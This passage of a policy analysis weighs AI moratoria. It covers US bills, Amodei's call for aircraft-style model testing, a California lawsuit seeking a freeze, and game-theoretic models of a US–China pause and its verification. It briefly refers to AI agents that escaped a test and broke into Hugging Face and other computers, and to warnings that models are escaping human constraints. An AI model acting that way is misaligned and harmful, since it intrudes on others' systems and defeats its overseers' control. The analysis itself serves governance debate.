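Sanders had already tried to slow AI by limiting data centres. His March 2026 draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), would halt construction of new ones until Congress had passed AI safeguards. This would be easy to enforce because large building sites are hard to hide, but developers could still release any model they trained in existing data centres.

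### Testing models like aircraft

Amodei's June 2026 proposal is closer to a deployment moratorium and would disrupt the industry less. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that Anthropic had supported laws such as SB 53 and RAISE because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and disclosure would help legislators find out. Amodei thinks this period of uncertainty ended with Mythos Preview. He argues that frontier models should now go through technical testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and that if a model falls short, the government should have its release "blocked or reversed."

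Under this plan, every model above a compute threshold would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could accelerate the other three.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block the model only if it decided that the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas. This limit is important because, in the Fable 5 case, the US government pulled a model without publishing any standard. The law would also include protections against political favouritism.

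Amodei's outline is only loosely comparable to aircraft certification. An airliner has to wait for its certificate, so a slow regulator delays it, whereas in his outline the government blocks a model once it has determined that the risk is unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, or the government hadn't decided, the developer might be free to release the model. His essay also doesn't specify a deadline for the decision or the size of the penalty. The principles he published in November would also let the authorities stop internal training.

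Congress already had a similar bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers from releasing an advanced system unless they had taken part, though they would not need to pass. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1m for each day of a violation and the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill has broader political backing than the Sanders–Casar bill because members of both parties support it.

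### Whether the penalties outweigh the gain

The table compares the penalties with the $15bn needed in the earlier example, for a developer with $50bn in turnover. The last row uses OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25tn.

| Law or bill | Penalty | Share of the $15bn |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1m per violation | 0.007% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $3m for a repeat violation | 0.02% |
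| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $365m for a year-long violation | 2.4% |
| EU AI Act | Up to $1.5bn | 10% |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Loss of a company worth $1.25tn | about 8,300% |

The Sanders–Casar bill calls its sanction a "corporate death penalty", which the news site MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Even a small chance of it would be enough. If *q* is the chance that a court dissolves the company, the expected penalty passes $15bn when

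*q* × 1,250 > 15, or *q* > 1.2%.

People who break the rule could also go to prison for up to 20 years, including for reckless violations, according to Reason. The threat of prison may deter executives more than any fine, because they cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

But prosecutors might be reluctant to seek dissolution, because it would cut off a leading developer's customers and wipe out many people's savings. A fine set as a multiple of the revenue from the unlawful model would be easier to impose and could still remove the gain. A power to shut down the model quickly would also work, and wouldn't require anyone to estimate the gain. Washington showed this in June by taking Fable 5 offline within hours. None of the Western statutes in the table provides anything as fast.

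### Federal law against state law

Developers and the Trump administration object to separate rules in each state, since a model goes on sale everywhere at once. They want federal law to override state law. So far Congress has refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws out of a budget bill. That September a House member introduced a bill for a temporary freeze. Congress Docket's entry for the bill, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, lists its referral to committees in December 2025 as the last action.

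Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so judges would decide whether any challenged law stands.

The most important state for a moratorium is California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters. If the state banned the sale of unapproved models to Californians, few developers could ignore it. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a similar California law, which bans the sale of pork from farms in any state that keep breeding pigs in very small pens. Unless Congress preempts such laws, a state could probably require developers to get approval before selling a model within its borders, but it would have more difficulty controlling sales elsewhere.

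Federal preemption of state laws could make blocking a release easier or harder. A federal law with the power to block releases would apply the same rules to developers across the country, which no state can do. But if the federal law required only disclosure and overrode stronger state laws, it would remove the most likely way to block a release while Congress is deadlocked.

### Asking a court for a freeze

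Four nonprofit groups have sued to get a halt without a new law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced their suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Existing models would stay on sale.

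The groups rely on section 17200 of California's business code, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No statute bans either by name. The groups argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their property, such as computer systems. These claims are close to California's legal definition of a public nuisance.

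They first have to show that they have lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The argument is plausible because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, that an organisation can meet the requirement this way. The spending must be a response to the practice and not just preparation for a lawsuit.

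The main claim is harder to prove. The complaint quotes warnings by the companies' own leaders, but a judge will want to know what harm a particular company's next model would do. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere are better evidence, since they are real intrusions into other people's computers. But they mostly support an order about how the companies test their agents, which is much narrower than a freeze.

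Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to order a pause, because California courts can decline to issue orders under this law that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy. Deciding when AI is safe enough for the companies to resume would be such a question. The companies could also argue that the legislature chose disclosure when it passed SB 53, but that argument is incomplete, because a law that regulates an activity does not necessarily permit everything it leaves out. They may add that training and releasing models is protected speech.

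A judge can grant a temporary order within days in an emergency, but a full case of this size would probably take years. Intentionally violating an injunction under this law carries a civil penalty of only $6,000, charged again for each day the violation continues. The small sum matters less than it would in a regulator's fine, because large companies rarely defy a court openly. If the groups did win, the order would stop five of the leading developers at the same time, which is an advantage over the government's treatment of Fable 5. More likely results are a narrow order, a settlement about testing, or the disclosure of internal documents that legislators could use. By mid-November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

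### Congress and the public

In September, Cappelletti judged the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans controlled. Swenson reports that Democrats won back control in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI. That improves the chances of hearings and a testing law, but a pause still faces three obstacles.

The bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors must introduce it again. Most bills then need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He has since seemed more open to guardrails, but a compulsory pause would contradict nearly everything he has said about AI. In practice, the bill would need many Republican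 votes.

Some of those votes may exist. Hawley, a Republican, has a bill of his own, and Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Casar is also preparing a narrower measure. After METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in November, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. It would restrict the internal research that a deployment moratorium leaves alone, but not releases, so the two rules would complement each other.

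Opinion polls show public support for regulation in general. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for that position, and the wording of a question easily influences people who have thought little about the subject. Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack, which probably made people more cautious.

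Support for a principle can fall once people learn its downsides, and neither question mentioned the possible loss of jobs, savings or a lead over China. Voters may also care more about other effects of AI. Cappelletti cites a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, which found that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Local anger about data centres gives politicians a reason to act against AI companies, but it leads more naturally to limits on construction than to safety tests.

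Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if Sanders's bill fails, he sees an audience for much more aggressive policy. Candidates for 2028 have begun publishing their own AI plans. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so unless he changes his mind or Congress overrides him, a compulsory federal pause is at least two years away. A law requiring outside testing could come sooner, since Amodei and Altman have asked for common safety standards and Trump could sign one without calling it a pause.

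## An agreement with China, and rivals who stay outside it

Even a federal law could not stop a developer in Beijing from releasing a stronger model. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that any American slowdown is therefore "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that the American companies were trying to avoid. He added that even if those projects escaped disaster, China could then dominate democracies militarily.

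### How long the lead lasts

Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *v* of their rivals' speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − *v* months every month, so it runs out after

*L* / (1 − *v*) months.

A six-month lead lasts six months if the Americans stop completely, a year if they work at half speed, and two and a half years at 80%.

This arithmetic applies to a training pause or pacing. Under a deployment moratorium, American developers would keep training, so their best models could stay ahead of China's indefinitely. But the public would get stronger models as soon as a Chinese company released them, and American developers would then lose customers to models that nobody had shown to be safe.

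Recent comparisons put the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, the range the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses in its scenarios. CAISI's assessment put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, and AISI's hacking tests put Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months behind Mythos 5. Both comparisons count from the day the American model became available, but its developer had it in-house before then, so the lead in unreleased models is probably longer.

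In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a lead in AI consists of. A country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival had more robots, factories and trained engineers, and a higher benchmark score doesn't by itself produce drones. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in models would become military domination. If being overtaken for a few months during a hold does little lasting harm, American developers can reasonably wait longer than the formula allows.

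### Why an open-weight release ends the hold at its level

Suppose American developers withhold a model that can break into well-protected networks, and six months later a Chinese company publishes the weights of one that is just as good. Attackers can then run it without safeguards, and nobody can recall it. From then on, withholding the American model denies that ability to the people defending the networks but not to attackers.

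The hold would still protect the public from anything stronger than the Chinese model. But a moratorium that binds only Americans would delay each new ability's public release only by about as long as Chinese models lag behind American ones. A six-month delay is useful to defenders, as the hold on Mythos Preview showed, but it is a poor substitute for a rule that lasts until someone has shown the model to be safe.

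A Chinese model that runs only on its developer's servers does less damage to a moratorium than one whose weights anyone can download. The developer can watch for misuse, the Chinese authorities can suspend the service, and other governments can block it.

An American moratorium might also slow followers that rely on distillation, since they could not copy a model they had no access to. Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation, as well as bans on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Shultz objects that distillation is a commercial problem for Anthropic rather than a threat to national security. Under a moratorium, distillation would be both, because it affects how soon an open copy appears.

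Other countries besides China could also stay outside an agreement. If a company in any of them published a more powerful model, people everywhere could use it despite a release ban. Small countries would find it harder to undermine an agreement to limit training, because they would first need a very large number of chips, which few companies make.

### Calculating catch-up time

A follower that is six months behind may need longer than six months to catch a leader that stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, explains this by separating the follower's own research from diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy.

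Let *G* be the gap in capability when the leader stops, *a* the amount the follower gains each month from its own research, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by diffusion. If these stay constant, the catch-up time is

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

Suppose the gap is 1, and each month the follower closes 13.3% of what remains through diffusion and a further 0.034 through its own work. At first it closes a sixth of the gap a month, so at that rate it is six months behind. But diffusion contributes less as the gap shrinks, so *T*, the time to close the whole gap, is 12 months. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six.

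In this example, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share. Gan gets the 80% figure by assuming a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the follower did all its own research, it would catch up in six months or less.

Governments can try to lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's full model, where computing power keeps growing, halving diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Both are much shorter than the years that many advocates of a pause want.

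### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Suppose both countries agree to stop improving their models but keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, the follower has 16 times the computing power and could do its own research four times as fast. If it started cheating then, it would reach the leader's frozen level in 5.74 months instead of 12, although the visible gap between them had not changed.

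The leader therefore has less and less time to discover cheating and respond. To see when this breaks the agreement, Gan gives each country the same four payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country caught cheating in time returns to the race, with a payoff of 1.0, while one that isn't caught in time gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%, because the expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from pausing. If the catch-up time is shorter, inspectors have to search more intensively to reach that 32%, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing.

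| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The limit comes at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of inspection would outweigh the agreement's value to either side. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

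How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. The limit falls to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, or if computing power doubles every three months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the limit rises to month 25.5, because pausing is then safer and so more valuable.

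A closer race is harder to stop. A follower country six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would initially need 4.4 months to catch up. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, no agreement between the two countries could hold. Export controls on chips may therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as harder to negotiate.

### What Gan's result depends on

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The finding that more chips make a secret breakout faster is more reliable. If the agreement froze the number of chips as well as the models, chip growth would no longer shorten the time a breakout takes.

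Two other assumptions weaken the conclusion. Gan treats the follower passing the leader's frozen level as decisive. But in his own simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the first day still reaches the final level of capability first, because it does research much faster. The deterrent is also weak, because a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would still succeed 68% of the time, a risk few defence ministries would accept.

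Gan's results on slowing alone raise a problem for Amodei's plan. One rule he tests makes the leader use an older model for its research, much like Amodei's proposed waiting period. In the scenario, the rule lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%, but raises the chance that either country causes one from 80% to 87%. It slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up. These percentages assume a 75% chance of disaster at full speed. Gan tests a particular version of the rule, so his result does not show that every waiting period would raise the overall risk, but a short one is safer than a long one if China does not adopt it too.

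A simple early pause does much better in the same scenario. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. An agreement therefore adds little in the first year, but it allows a longer pause, since a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead. The 29% and 27% figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other, for instance by defending everyone against it.

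### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Gan assumes that each country prefers a joint pause to a race. Roussel and colleagues examine when that is true. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that races is faster but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
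- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost *C* of losing control, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1
- the uncertainty *σ* about whether anyone can build superintelligence and who would get there first.

If its rival pauses, a state does best by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1,

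where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state pauses even though its rival races. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the formulas give these results:

| Stable outcome | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
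| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

In a wide range of cases, whether two evenly matched states pause depends on trust. Each would pause if it expected the other to, so diplomacy and verification could lead both to pause. When one state is clearly ahead, the obstacle is the state behind, currently China, which sees the leader's caution as a chance to overtake.

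A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a pause once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because a state that doubts it can win has less reason to take the risk.

Roussel and colleagues admit that there is little room for a moratorium now but think it is growing. Their evidence is the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit and the institutes that governments founded after it. These show that more people are worried, but they are weaker evidence of how the two governments that matter would weigh the danger against winning. In the model, President Trump's September remarks about extinction and winning superintelligence imply a low *C* and a *W* close to 1. Anthony Aguirre, one of the paper's seven authors,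 also heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

The 15% matters at least as much as *C*. A government that put the risk at 1% but expected the same gain in speed from racing would need a *C* of about 38 to keep to a joint pause with an evenly matched rival. Two governments could agree that losing control would be terrible and still race because they thought it unlikely.

Even when both states pause in this model, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins. The result therefore supports a slow, careful race more than an indefinite ban. The model also leaves out secret cheating, which is the focus of Gan's analysis.

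### Checking a release and checking a training run

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility open to monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

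The registration limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hidden cluster just below the registration limit would need roughly five years to reach the training limit. To finish within a couple of months, a cheater would have to hide hundreds of chips.

Because better algorithms would undermine these limits, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the weakest part of their draft, because inspectors can't easily tell what researchers are working on, which makes research harder to check than chips. The draft relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of monitoring to enforce it.

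A ban on releases would need much less machinery:

| | Ban on release | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| How a rival finds a breach | It opens an account or downloads the weights | It counts chips, inspects data centres and recruits informants |
| Likely time to find it | Days | Months |
| How it can respond | Release a finished model of its own | Restart training and try to catch up |
| What stays hidden | Everything a state does with unreleased models | Small or disguised training runs |

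A release ban would be easier to sustain between states than a training limit, partly for the reason in the third row. Both countries would have finished models in reserve, so one that broke the ban would gain only a few days' advantage in the market. Under a training limit, a country that cheated might be months ahead before anyone noticed.

A release ban would also do less to reassure a government. Washington mainly fears what the Chinese army might do with a powerful model, and a state could give an unreleased model to its armed forces and spy agencies without any outsider seeing it. An agreement on releases would protect the public in both countries from criminals and careless products, but it would have almost no effect on the military race.

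Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. Inspecting data centres carries this risk. Those that train commercial models may also be used for secret government work, and neither country would want the other's inspectors inside. Gan's model leaves this risk out, so monitoring may have greater drawbacks in practice than he assumes.

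An agreement also needs a way to end. Finke's July 2026 paper on limits to training recommended a fixed period, followed by conditions that a new organisation would set. Gan's baseline example is a reason to keep that first period short, because a review after 12 months would come while both countries still gained from complying, but one after 24 months would come too late. A right to withdraw needs a notice period, because a country that could leave overnight could prepare its breakout legally.

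### Amodei's ladder

In September, Amodei ranked four possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, summarises them:

| Agreement | Amodei's verdict |
|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Feasible |
| Tests of new models before release, run by an international standards organisation | Difficult to enforce |
| A speed limit on AI that builds its own successors | Barely possible |
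| A complete pause | Not likely in the near future |

Some people doubt that even a narrow agreement to block requests for help with biological weapons is realistic. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls proposals for such an agreement disconnected from reality. History partly supports this view, since the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. Still, neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, so both have a reason to make their own developers block these requests whether or not the other does.

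Amodei's precedent for the speed limit is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites can't detect whether a model is helping to design its successor. A similar agreement on AI would therefore need inspectors or monitored chips.

A deployment moratorium would be a stronger form of the second rung, in which a model that failed the tests could not go on sale. A narrower version might be enough to solve the problem of followers. The two countries could agree to ban publishing the weights of any model above a set level of hacking or biological ability. Each side could check compliance by downloading and testing the other's published models. But published weights can't be recalled, so a single breach would be permanent.

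Amodei rejected a pause in his November essay, but his position has since shifted a little. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that, a week after the essay, he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, and again warned the United States against delaying alone.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI as a major topic of Xi's three-day visit to the White House in September. The visit ended on 25 September with a two-month extension of the countries' trade truce, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). The US also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

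The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it does not restrain anyone. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack. Washington could quickly call to explain that the agents had escaped from a test. Amodei applauded the channel in a footnote to his November essay.

Outside groups wanted the dialogue to go further. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to define their most urgent safety concerns and share research. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and prepare ways to verify an agreement. Preparing for verification is valuable because inspectors and monitored chips take years to develop, and without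 them neither government could safely sign a limit on training.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the result differently. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks.

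None of these accounts mentions a limit on releases or training. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, and a promise to keep AI under human control doesn't specify how to judge whether a model breaks it. The two governments have accepted that they share a problem, which is a necessary but early step.

### Would China hold back?

China might refuse an agreement because it is behind. It has the most to gain if the United States stops, but a joint freeze would lock in its disadvantage. Amodei also wants to keep export controls during negotiations, so China would be promising restraint to a country that was openly trying to widen the gap. Chinese companies publish their models' weights partly to win users from better-known American products, and a ban would take away that advantage. Roussel and colleagues note that after the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, the head of Alibaba announced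 a plan to build it, with more than $53bn of investment. Parekh summarizes China's approach as acknowledging the risk at the top while continuing to release models.

The case that China might hold back has become stronger. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Also in November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

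An essay takes little effort to write, and Beijing may hope that such warnings will slow the Americans. But the Party tolerates no rival centre of power in China, so it has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody controls. It also has the means to act, because Chinese companies already wait for permission before opening a chatbot to the public. Shultz is right that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

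A joint freeze could also benefit the country that is behind. If AI is about to speed up its own development, the leader may soon pull so far ahead that the other country can never catch up, and a freeze would prevent that. Without a freeze, Beijing might take more dangerous steps. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before it succeeded. A large American lead can therefore make China more willing to either negotiate or fight.

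In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have American developers resume, going as slowly as they could without losing.

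The risk of that plan depends on how long the opening pause lasts. A three-month pause would use up about half of a six-month lead by the simple formula, and less if followers depend heavily on copying. That loss is acceptable, but three months might not be long enough for a negotiation, and American companies would be under pressure to resume from the first day.

A hold on releases would be an easier first step for the Americans, because they could keep training and would give up none of their lead in unreleased models. It would also be less convincing, because Chinese officials would see American companies keeping their strongest models to themselves and could reasonably suspect that they were preparing to use them. To make the hold credible, the companies would have to let someone Beijing trusts see what those models were doing.
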